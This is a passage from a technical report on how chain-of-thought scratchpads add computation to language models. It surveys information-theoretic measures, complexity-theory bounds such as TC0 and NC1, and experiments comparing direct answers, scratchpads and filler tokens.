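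The result depends on V, so the choice of V sets the baseline. If V contains every network of a given size that answers in one forward pass, with any weights, then zero V-information means that no amount of training would have made a direct answer better than a guess. If V contains only the unaided model and a version that ignores the prompt, a low value may just reflect poor training. A rise in V-information also doesn't show where the gain came from, since a search result that supplies a missing fact raises it too. Measuring mutual information as well helps identify the source. If V-information rises while mutual information stays the same, the gain came from computation.

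### Epiplexity

V-information concerns how well a limited observer can predict one particular thing. Finzi and colleagues ask a broader question, which is how much structure such an observer can learn from a whole body of data. They consider all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and pick the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data using the program. For the winning program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Roughly, epiplexity measures the patterns that the observer can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

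These definitions address three apparent paradoxes. First, classical theory says that deterministic processing cannot create information, yet AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from the rules and a short training algorithm, and ended up with megabytes of learned weights. Second, classical theory says that the order of the data makes no difference, yet it is easy to predict a product from its two prime factors and hard to predict the factors from the product. Third, a model that fits its training data perfectly should contain no more structure than the process that generated the data, but it may need more. For example, a mystery writer can choose the culprit first, while a reader trying to predict the name has to work it out from the clues.

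A proof about pseudorandom generators addresses the first paradox. If a secure generator stretches a seed of k bits into n bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is still only k bits. But to any observer limited to polynomial time, the output looks like almost n bits of noise. The computation has created apparent information, but none of it is learnable structure.

In their experiments, they looked for cases in which computation also creates structure. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that hold 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models on 100 million tokens to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict almost perfectly, so the data had little epiplexity and little entropy. Under rule 30, they made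 no progress, so the data had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short and ran for the same number of steps, so a bound based on program length would be about the same for all three.

Another experiment comes close to testing scratchpads. On rule 54, the team compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that generated the intermediate rows first. Neither used tools or outside facts. With little computing power, the direct model did better, and it seems to have learned an increasingly elaborate set of shortcuts about which patterns move and collide. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly overtook it, and the measured epiplexity dropped. The team suggests that this model had probably learned the simple rule and was applying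 it repeatedly. If so, writing out the steps allowed a short program to replace a long one.

Measuring epiplexity is difficult because nobody can search through all programs. The team restricts the search to neural networks and estimates how many bits it takes to encode a training run. The quick method measures the area between the training-loss curve and its final value. A more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives values several times smaller, although the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing datasets than as absolute amounts.

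High epiplexity does not guarantee a useful skill. In a test on chess games, models that saw the final position before the moves acquired more structure than models that saw the moves first. After further training on chess tasks, they were better at judging who was ahead but no better at solving puzzles. So neither the data-processing inequality nor epiplexity settles whether training on a model's own output helps. Zenil and colleagues point out that a successor trained only to reproduce its predecessor's output will, at best, reproduce it. Improvement also requires a way to select the better outputs, such as a proof checker or an experiment.

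### Measuring the gain from a single step

If a scratchpad makes information usable, it should be possible to see which steps do so. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, measure how much each step improves the prediction of the correct answer Y. With X_j for the working up to step j, the information gain of that step is

E[log p(Y|X_j)] − E[log p(Y|X_{j−1})]

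To estimate the information gained from a step, they train a second model, the supervisor, to predict the correct answer from partial working. The gain is the drop in the supervisor's average loss when it also sees that step. A correct step should help the supervisor, and they assume that a step the first model has not learned to perform will not.

In one test, Llama-3-8B received two numbers x and y below 100,000 and had to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y, without tools. Its accuracy on the three steps was 80%, 98% and 42%. The estimated gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, so the gain was lowest at the last step, where the model made the most errors. In another test, GPT-4 wrote solutions to school maths problems with a deliberate error in every multiplication. The gain was 0.026 for multiplication and about 1 for the other operations. A rival method, which predicts from partial working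 whether the final answer will be right, also wrongly identified subtraction as a source of error, because the team had arranged for subtraction to appear only in solutions with wrong final answers.

Results on less artificial data were weaker. On solutions to competition problems that people had marked step by step, the method classified 74% of steps correctly, compared with 69% for the rival method, but it raised false alarms about twice as often.

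Ton and colleagues define the gain from a step as mutual information, but the gains they measure for arithmetic cannot be mutual information. The numbers x and y already determine 3x + 2y, so a perfect predictor with access to both would gain nothing from any step. The measured gains are positive because the supervisor is a limited network that predicts the answer better when given the intermediate work. In effect, the method estimates V-information, with the supervisor as the observer. A wrong step can therefore score well. If a model always wrote a sum that was too large by one, a trained supervisor could learn to subtract one, and the step would greatly improve its prediction.

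The supervisor also has to learn from correct answers, which are not available for new problems. Many researchers therefore track how certain the model becomes as it writes, which is easier. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple counterexample that a model can grow more certain without making progress.

A question has two possible answers, and the model starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. It then writes one reasoning step, which takes one of two forms with equal probability. After the first form, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9. After the second, it gives it 0.1. In both cases the model has become more certain, since the entropy of its answer falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) The expected gain on the true answer is

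½ ln(0.9/0.5) + ½ ln(0.1/0.5) = ½ ln 0.36 ≈ −0.51 nats

So the model always becomes more confident, but its score on this measure gets worse on average. The average probability of the correct answer stays at 0.5, the mean of 0.9 and 0.1. The score gets worse because the logarithm falls more when the probability drops from 0.5 to 0.1 than it rises when the probability increases from 0.5 to 0.9. The step is a coin toss that the model treats as evidence. By the data-processing inequality, such a toss carries no information about the truth, and an observer who knew how the step was produced would have stayed at 0.5.

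Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues then tested how often certainty and correctness rise together in real models. They let 16 open models, none with tools, write up to 600 tokens per problem. At intervals they sampled 16 continuations to estimate the model's uncertainty and the probability it gave the correct answer. They report a correlation that is positive when the probability of the correct answer rises as uncertainty falls.

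On school maths problems, the correlation was −0.32 for the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for the version trained to follow instructions. In a separate experiment, training a small pretrained model on worked solutions turned its correlation from negative to positive. But pretraining alone is sometimes enough for a positive correlation, since the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.78 on the school maths problems. Shuffling the tokens of the working in four of the models reduced the correlation to around zero.

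The correlation can also reverse on harder problems. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model with reasoning training, it was 0.80 on school maths and −0.77 on competition algebra, so growing certainty was a good sign on the first set and a bad sign on the second. The 600-token limit, which applied to both sets, may be partly responsible, because such models usually write much more on competition problems. Anyone who wants to use growing certainty as evidence of progress first has to check it on problems of similar difficulty with known answers.

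## Problems that need a scratchpad: results from complexity theory

The prime factors of 8051 follow from the number itself, so finding them takes computation but no further information. Whether a model can find them without a scratchpad depends on how much computation fits into one forward pass, a question that complexity theory partly answers.

The baseline in this section is an unaided model with the best possible weights, a tougher comparison than any particular trained model. The extended system adds a scratchpad of limited length. Neither has tools, so no information enters beyond the prompt. A "problem" is a family of yes-or-no questions with inputs of every length n, and a network of fixed size solves it only if it answers correctly at every length.

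### Four classes of problems

Theorists usually compare transformers with circuits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines a circuit as a set of gates wired together without loops. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth is the time the circuit takes if its gates work in parallel.

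Four classes matter here, and each contains the one before it:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, with a number of gates polynomial in n. Such circuits can multiply, divide and sort whole numbers. They can also compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s.
- NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of n, but each gate takes only a few inputs. It includes every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, meaning a device that reads the input once from left to right and has a fixed number of internal states.
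- L contains the problems that a program can solve with working memory proportional to log n, which is enough to remember a few positions in the input. Such a program can follow a chain of pointers from one entry in a list to the next.
- P contains everything a program can solve in polynomial time, including systems of linear equations.

Nobody has proved that any of these four classes differs from any other. Fixed-depth circuits might be able to solve everything in P, though few theorists believe it. Without such proofs, theorists use complete problems, which are the hardest in their class. If a smaller class contains a problem that is complete for a larger one, the two classes are the same.

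### Why a direct answer stays within TC⁰

In each transformer layer, attention computes a weighted average of information from many positions, and then a feedforward network processes each position separately. Averaging n numbers requires addition and division, and circuits with majority gates can do both at a fixed depth for any n. The feedforward network's size doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Each layer therefore corresponds to a fixed number of levels of gates, so a network with a fixed number of layers corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth, however long the prompt.

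The argument allows each number inside the network a precision proportional to log n bits, enough to represent a position in the prompt. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, note that the limit would be lower with a fixed number of bits. Transformers would then fall within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates and does not include parity. They also stress that TC⁰ is only an upper limit, so a transformer may still be unable to solve a problem inside it.

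### Rearranging five objects

Suppose five objects stand in places 1 to 5, and the prompt lists a series of moves that rearrange them. The move 23451 sends the object in place 1 to place 2, the object in place 2 to place 3, and so on, with the object in place 5 going to place 1. The question is whether every object ends up where it started.

Take the list 23451, 21345, 13254, 12543. The scratchpad keeps a five-digit record of where each object is, starting from 12345. To apply a move, the model replaces each digit in the record with the place to which the move sends it:

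1. 23451 turns 12345 into 23451.
2. 21345 swaps places 1 and 2, which turns 23451 into 13452.
3. 13254 swaps places 2 and 3, and also 4 and 5, which turns 13452 into 12543.
4. 12543 swaps places 3 and 5, which turns 12543 into 12345.

A model with a scratchpad can track how a list of moves rearranges five objects by writing down the running product of the moves so far. Five objects have only 120 arrangements, so this record always takes one of 120 values, however many moves there are. The model computes each new record from the latest one and the next move, and a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every combination. A list of n moves therefore takes n written steps, and each step easily fits into one pass.

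Without a scratchpad, the network has to combine all the moves within its fixed number of layers. It can work in parallel, combining the first move with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 moves take 10 rounds and 2,000 take 11. This method puts the problem in NC¹, but the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers does not.

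A cleverer method that always takes the same number of rounds is very unlikely to exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites David Barrington's 1986 theorem that the problem is complete for NC¹ when there are five or more objects. Such a fixed-depth method would therefore imply that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. So this problem separates direct answers from scratchpads if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which is widely believed but unproven.

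Even if the conjecture is true, it does not establish how long the list must be before a given network fails. If every layer could do one round of combining, 28 layers would be enough for a list of 2²⁸ moves, or about 268 million.

### What scratchpads of different lengths add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer allowed to write t(n) steps for an input of length n can simulate t(n) steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer and its scratchpad with memory proportional to t(n) + log n, or in roughly t(n)² + n² time.

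These results give a ladder. The step counts in the second column ignore constant factors.

| Steps allowed | If n = 1,000 | What the steps make possible | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (baseline) | TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | No known example | L |
| About n | 1,000 | Every finite-state problem, including the five objects | Memory proportional to n, time about n² |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Finding whether one-way links lead from one point to another | Time about n⁴ |
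| Any polynomial | Varies | Everything in P | P |

The last row is an exact match, so a transformer with a polynomial scratchpad can solve every problem in P and no others. But some problems in P take n³ steps or more, and n³ is a billion for an input of 1,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

In the proof, the transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording the machine's new state, what it wrote on its tape and which way it moved. Before each step, the transformer has to work out which symbol is under the machine's reading head. It adds up all the moves so far to find the head's position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there.

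Attention computes averages, so a total of 6 appears as 6/10 at the tenth token and as 6/20 at the twentieth, and the network cannot compare the two numbers directly. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a list of numbers. If x is the total and i is the position, the network forms the list (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and rescales it to length 1. This removes i, and two such lists have an inner product of exactly 1 only if their totals are equal. Earlier constructions needed extra parts such as an external memory, which a later section covers.

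The positive results assume a slightly idealised network. Its attention is split equally among the positions that share the top score, no position can attend to itself, and normalisation can apply to a chosen part of the network's internal values. Its numerical precision grows with log(n + t(n)). The upper limits hold without the three architectural assumptions. Whether each increase in scratchpad length adds real power also depends on conjectures. The claim that linear scratchpads add something requires TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The claim that logarithmic ones cannot solve reachability along one-way links requires L to be smaller than NL, a class between L and P for which that problem is complete.

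According to Merrill and Sabharwal, Feng and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that a scratchpad lets transformers solve a particular problem in modular arithmetic that they probably can't solve otherwise. Li and colleagues (2024) compared scratchpads with circuits. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues showed that a scratchpad of T steps can evaluate any circuit with T gates, and that one of log n steps stays within TC⁰. The second result tightens the limit of L in the table and suggests that a very short scratchpad may add nothing.

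Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. With polynomially many steps, these networks can solve every problem that has polynomial-size circuits, the class P/poly. P/poly includes some problems that no program can solve, because whoever designs the network for each length can build the answers into it. Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths, so they get the more realistic class P.

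### More steps always help, eventually

The ladder leaves open whether a slightly longer scratchpad lets a model solve more problems. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that it does once the scratchpad is at least as long as the input. For example, with an input of length n, a model can solve some problems in n^1.01 steps that it cannot solve in a number of steps proportional to n.

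The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result that Turing machines can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. Translating from transformers to Turing machines and back loses so much efficiency that the theorem alone only shows a gain from t steps to t⁹. Padding the input with blank symbols extends the result to smaller increases, such as from n steps to n^1.01. A padded input is longer, so the same number of steps is smaller relative to its length. If n^1.01 steps solved no more problems than n steps, padding would extend this equality to larger and larger numbers of steps until it contradicted the gain from t to t⁹.

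The theorem doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture, but it only compares longer scratchpads with shorter ones. Merrill and Sabharwal's time limit extends the argument to direct answers, because a Turing machine can simulate a direct answer in roughly n² time. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems take longer than this but no more than n³. A scratchpad of n³ steps therefore solves some problems that no direct answer can, even if TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. However, these problems come from an abstract existence proof. For the five objects, the separation still depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

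### An unconditional bound for a specific task

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a separation for a specific task without relying on any conjecture. They describe their result as the first unconditional lower bound for decoder-only transformers with more than one layer. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, each token can attend only to earlier tokens.

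The task is a chain of lookups through L tables. The result from each table, together with part of a query, determines which entry to look up in the next. The tables come in reverse order, so the prompt begins with the longest one, which is needed last, and ends with the query. The network therefore has to process the longest table before it reaches the information that determines which entry it needs, and the positions in that table cannot use information from later in the prompt.

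They prove that a network with L layers cannot solve this task if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads in each layer, d is the size of each head and p is the number of bits of precision. The product on the left measures how much information a position can receive in one layer. The proof goes through the layers one at a time, and shows that after each layer there are still many versions of the remaining tables that later positions cannot tell apart. After the last layer, some of these versions require different answers, but the network gives the same answer to all of them.

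A one-layer network that writes L steps can do the task with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n. So can a network with L + 1 layers and no scratchpad. The theorem therefore shows that a scratchpad can make up for missing layers, but for any given chain, one extra layer would also be enough.

The bound is also far too weak to apply to real models. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) rearranges the inequality to find the shortest prompt to which it applies. Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, has 28 layers with 28 heads of size 128. Multiplying the number of heads, the head size and 16 bits of precision gives 57,344. The prompt would need 57,344 to the power 2¹¹² tokens, or about 10 to the power 10^34.4. Most of this comes from the number of layers, but a single layer of the same width would still need a prompt of about 10⁷⁶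 tokens.

Kurtulush therefore treats the theorem as a reason to measure how well real models perform with and without a scratchpad. The next section covers such measurements.

### How long a scratchpad has to be

Written steps take time and money to generate, so it matters how short a scratchpad can be. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum scratchpad lengths for transformers with hard attention, a simplification in which each attention head attends to only one position.

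If the scratchpad grows more slowly than the input, one can provably fix a small share of the input symbols, say 10%, so that the other 90% no longer affect the answer. This happens because all the attention heads attend only to the fixed symbols. It does no harm on some problems, such as checking whether every bit is a 1, where a single 0 settles the answer.

Parity is different because even when all the bits but one are fixed, the remaining bit still decides the answer. A scratchpad for parity must therefore grow in proportion to the input's length. The obvious method, writing the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, is the shortest possible up to a constant factor. Amiri and colleagues prove that the same holds for every finite-state problem outside AC⁰, while those inside AC⁰ need no scratchpad. Multiplication, finding a median and finding a path through a graph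 also need scratchpads at least proportional to the input's length.

These results don't depend on any unproven conjecture, but they don't carry over directly to real transformers, whose attention is soft and can average over many positions. Parity is in TC⁰, and other researchers have constructed soft-attention transformers that compute it in one pass, so the bound for parity doesn't hold for soft attention in general.

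It still matches the team's experiments with transformers trained on strings of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when the scratchpad included every running parity, or every second or third one, but not when it was much sparser. Scratchpads made of dots helped far less, even when they were much longer than the input.

### Scratchpads and reasoning in hidden states

Xu and Sato compare scratchpads with two designs that feed the network's activations back into it. One is the looped transformer, and the other is Coconut, which uses the final layer's output as its next input instead of a token.

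In the five-object example, combining 1,000 moves in pairs takes 999 combinations, in 10 rounds. A scratchpad records one combination at a time, so it needs about 1,000 steps. A looped transformer can do all the combinations in a round at once, so it needs about 10 loops. In general, the number of written steps depends on the size of the circuit that solves a problem, while the number of loops depends on the circuit's depth.

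Xu and Sato show that a looped transformer with (log n)^k loops can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, which is defined like TC⁰ except that the depth can grow as (log n)^k. With the same number of scratchpad steps instead of loops, a transformer can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). If these classes differ, as theorists generally assume, loops are more powerful than the same number of written steps.

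This comparison favors loops in some ways. The looped network's width has to grow with the size of the circuit, and the comparison allows a different network for each input length. Each loop also processes the whole sequence again, while a written step processes one new token. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a written step still take a similar amount of time, because parallel hardware handles loops efficiently. The number of loops also has to grow with the input. A model that always runs its layers two or four times, like the looped models described at the start of this report, has a fixed depth and so remains within TC⁰.

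Scratchpads have an advantage over reasoning in hidden states on some counting problems, such as estimating how many ways there are to colour a graph so that neighbouring points differ. Counting exactly is often infeasible, but random sampling sometimes gives a reliable estimate. A model that samples its tokens can make random choices and write them down. Xu and Sato prove that such a model can use a scratchpad to solve some counting problems that deterministic reasoning in hidden states cannot. But they allow random choices only in the scratchpad, so the advantage may come more from the randomness than from the writing.

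### The serial depth of one pass

The theorems so far describe how the necessary resources grow with n. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead calculates how many operations particular models can carry out one after another in a single pass. Each operation either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Adding up many numbers counts as several operations in sequence, because a circuit has to add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

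The paper illustrates the method with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply and one to apply a function. The second takes 4 steps, one to multiply, two to add four numbers, and one to apply a function. The output takes 3 steps, one to multiply and two to add four numbers. The total depth is therefore 9.

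For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 steps. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the total is 11,662. The figures for the smaller Gemma 3 models are 4,490 for 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion and 8,754 for 12 billion.

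These figures are upper bounds. Another circuit might compute the same function with less depth, and the trained weights may not use the available depth well, so a figure of 11,662 does not mean that the model can do 11,662 steps of reasoning in one pass. If every circuit for some task were deeper than that, the task would certainly be too much for one pass. But proving that no shallower circuit exists is extremely difficult, as the open question of whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ shows. The calculation is more useful for comparing designs.

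### What training finds

All these results are about the best possible weights, which training may not find. Huang and colleagues give one of the few proofs that it sometimes does. They studied a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors. It learned from short worked examples of problems like the one with five objects, in which a series of moves changes a state. They proved that the trained network can solve these problems with a scratchpad, including some that are complete for NC¹.

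The model can handle lists much longer than those it saw in training if exactly one move leads from any state to any other. If several moves can lead from one state to another, it can handle lists only up to a constant multiple of the training length, because its attention spreads over entries that look relevant but aren't.

For the five objects, whether the case is favourable depends on what the scratchpad records. Recording the whole arrangement is the favourable case, because exactly one move turns any given arrangement into any other. Following a single object is the unfavourable case, because 24 different moves take an object from place 1 to place 3. Huang and colleagues prove that even then the network can learn to solve longer lists by training on its own solutions, doubling the length at each stage. Their proofs cover a very small network and an artificial task, and the first stage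 needs worked solutions from outside.

Parity shows that training can also fail where suitable weights exist. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers to give the parity of a string without a scratchpad. With eight-bit strings and 65,536 training examples, the networks got only 50% to 59% right even on their training examples, although there are only 256 possible strings. One explanation, from earlier work by Hahn and Rofin, is that changing any bit changes the answer, so the weights have to be so exact that gradient descent rarely finds them. Amiri and colleagues report that a scratchpad greatly reduces this problem, because each written step depends on only a few symbols.

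Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do in a single pass, including TC⁰, against experiments on 19 tasks. They classified each task as easy or hard under each theory. They trained small transformers on the tasks and checked whether some of these models could handle inputs longer than any in training. They also gave most of the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off.

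No theory matched all the results. C-RASP, a simple programming language that can be translated into transformers, was the most accurate for the small transformers and was right on 16 of 19 tasks, while TC⁰ was right on 10. For the pretrained models, C-RASP was right on 12 of 17 tasks and TC⁰ on only 4. But most of the tasks were hard, so predicting that every task was hard would have been right on 11 of 19 for the small transformers and 15 of 17 for the pretrained models.

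The low score for TC⁰ does not contradict the theorems, because TC⁰ is an upper limit. "Easy" means only that the theorems do not rule a task out. The models failed in every experiment at the two tasks classified as hard under TC⁰, both of which involved finding a path through a graph. Some other failures clearly came from training. For example, small transformers could not learn to tell whether a graph contained a particular link from feedback on the final answer alone, but they could with feedback on every link.

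When Altabaa and colleagues switched reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at the largest size they tried. The exceptions were binary addition, bracket matching (probably because of the answer format) and one version of a retrieval task. It solved both finding paths through graphs, which is outside TC⁰ if the usual conjectures hold, and parity, which is inside TC⁰. So when a scratchpad turns failure into success, the task may have been impossible in one pass, or it may have been possible but training didn't produce weights that could do it.

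## Testing a model with and without its scratchpad

Researchers can rarely tell from the theorems about depth what a particular trained model can do in one pass, so they measure it. They give the model the same questions with and without a scratchpad, using its performance without one as the baseline. The model has no tools in either condition, so it gets no information beyond the prompt.

### How to force a direct answer

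The tester first tells the model to give only its answer. Models trained to reason usually write a scratchpad before they reply, so the tester also has to suppress that. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) did this with the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 by starting its reply with an empty reasoning block.

Models don't always follow such instructions, so the tester also caps the length of the output. But a number like 48,972 can take several tokens, and a cap that fits the answer may also fit some working. For the sum (47 × 86 + 39) × 12, the text "4042, 4081, 48972" contains every intermediate result and is only a few tokens longer than the answer alone. The tester therefore has to check that the answer comes first. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tracked where each model's answers appeared in the output and tailored their answer-extraction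 software to each model and dataset.

The prompt and the sampling rule should stay the same in both conditions, except for the instruction about whether to write out working. It also helps to sort the questions by serial depth, meaning the number of dependent steps each one requires. If the unaided model fails because it runs out of layers, its accuracy should fall as serial depth grows, while accuracy with a scratchpad should fall much less.

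Finally, the tester should compare the two sets of answers question by question. In one test by Kurtulush, a model scored 90.5% on 800 science questions both with and without a scratchpad. It got 39 questions right only with the scratchpad and another 39 only without it, so the result changed on 78 questions even though the totals were equal. McNemar's test, the usual statistical test for such comparisons, uses only the questions where the result changed. If the scratchpad makes no difference, these should split about evenly between the two conditions.

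### Three models on five benchmarks

Kurtulush compared direct answers with scratchpad answers on three open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B). All three can follow instructions, but none has a separate reasoning phase before it replies. Each model made one attempt per question and always generated the most probable next token.

The study used five benchmarks. GSM8K has school maths problems that take two to eight steps, and MATH has competition problems. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions. Kurtulush took 800 questions from each of these four, plus all 164 programming problems in HumanEval, which OpenAI's researchers wrote to test Codex.

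The models could write up to 2,048 tokens with a scratchpad. Without one, the limit was 32 tokens, except on MATH (64) and HumanEval (256). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without a scratchpad and then with one.

| Benchmark | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
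| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

The scratchpad raised scores by 54 to 68 percentage points on the two maths benchmarks and by 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC. Kurtulush had expected it to have no effect or to lower scores on MMLU and ARC, reasoning that these questions need little serial computation and that extra text adds noise, but scores did not fall.

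The scratchpad also helped more on maths problems that needed more steps. Without a scratchpad, Qwen 32B solved 54% of GSM8K problems whose reference solution takes one calculation, 18% of those that take four to six, and 7% of those that take seven or more, although only 14 problems were that long. With a scratchpad, it stayed above 91% at every length. On MATH, where Kurtulush used the number of equations as a rough measure of steps, its score fell from 46% to 15% without a scratchpad as the number of equations rose, and from 88% to 83% with one.

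Kurtulush repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, in case the models had seen GSM8K in training. The gains were 60 to 65 points, compared with 54 to 68 on the originals, so memorised answers probably don't explain them.

The results for HumanEval are much harder to interpret. The scratchpad lowered Qwen 7B's score by 28.7 points and raised Qwen 32B's by 23.2. A direct answer here is a whole program, so even without a scratchpad a model can build on code it has already written. The test therefore compares writing code immediately with explaining it first. Kurtulush has no explanation for the smaller model's drop. Oddly, the smaller model also beat the larger one at direct coding. The paper's breakdown by depth implies that the larger model's direct score was about 16%, not 62%. These figures need an independent check before anyone relies on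 them.

MMLU and ARC questions are so common online that the models may have memorised many of the answers. A model can recall a memorised answer without a scratchpad, however much work the question would otherwise take. Kurtulush did not test altered versions of these questions, so the small gains don't show that the questions are computationally shallow.

The labels for types of computation were also unreliable. Kurtulush assigned one type to each benchmark, then had another model, Gemma-2-27B, label 964 questions individually. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, below the target of 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On ARC, the labels matched for 1.5% of questions. Most of those disagreements were between two types that both count as shallow. The trends within GSM8K and MATH rely on counted steps, not these labels.

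Kurtulush publicly registered the hypotheses and statistical tests in May 2026, but had already seen Qwen 7B's overall scores on GSM8K and MMLU. The study omits reasoning models, so its direct-answer scores are a poor guide to current systems.

### The same pattern across more tasks

Sprague and colleagues had found a similar split on a much larger scale. They searched the papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared scratchpads with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as following an algorithm, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

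They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets. Scratchpads gave little or no benefit on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension, though people often call these reasoning tasks. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. This split is slightly circular, because a model may write an equals sign only when it has a scratchpad to write it in. But it suggests that Kurtulush's small average gain on MMLU may combine a large gain on a few calculation questions with almost none on the rest.

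Another experiment separated planning from execution. The models first turned each maths problem into a short Python program. They then either gave the answer directly from the program, worked through it in a scratchpad, or passed it to a Python interpreter. For many models and datasets, most of the scratchpad's benefit came from working through the program step by step, which gave much better results than answering directly from it. In most settings, the interpreter did better still. So the scratchpad mainly helped the models carry out calculations they could already set up.

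These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, mostly prompted to "think step by step" and without the reasoning training now common. Sprague and colleagues also point out that a scratchpad uses more computation than a direct answer, so a fair comparison should give both methods the same amount. Kurtulush's comparison doesn't equalize computation either.

### Replacing the steps with dots

A scratchpad gives the model both extra text and extra forward passes. To separate their effects, testers replace the written reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, and measure how much of the scratchpad's improvement remains.

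At each filler dot, the network can compute something from the question, and later positions can use the result. But the tester fixes the dots in advance, so they can't carry a result from the top of the network back to the bottom, which is what happens when a model writes "4042" and then reads it. More dots therefore let the model do more calculations in parallel, but they don't lengthen the chain of calculations that depend on one another.

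Early results suggested that large models could not benefit from filler. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The study replaced the model's reasoning with ellipses, up to the length of its longest scratchpad for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any set and fell slightly on some.

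Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers can nevertheless learn to use filler. They trained a small four-layer network with 34 million parameters on a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the question is whether any three add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

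This is hard to do in one pass because an attention layer compares tokens only in pairs. With filler, the network can use each dot to add up one pair, and the next layer can look for a third string that completes it. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, the network reached 100% accuracy with filler. Without filler, it reached 66%, which was close to guessing, despite training for five times as many steps. On lists of six, it could learn the task with or without filler.

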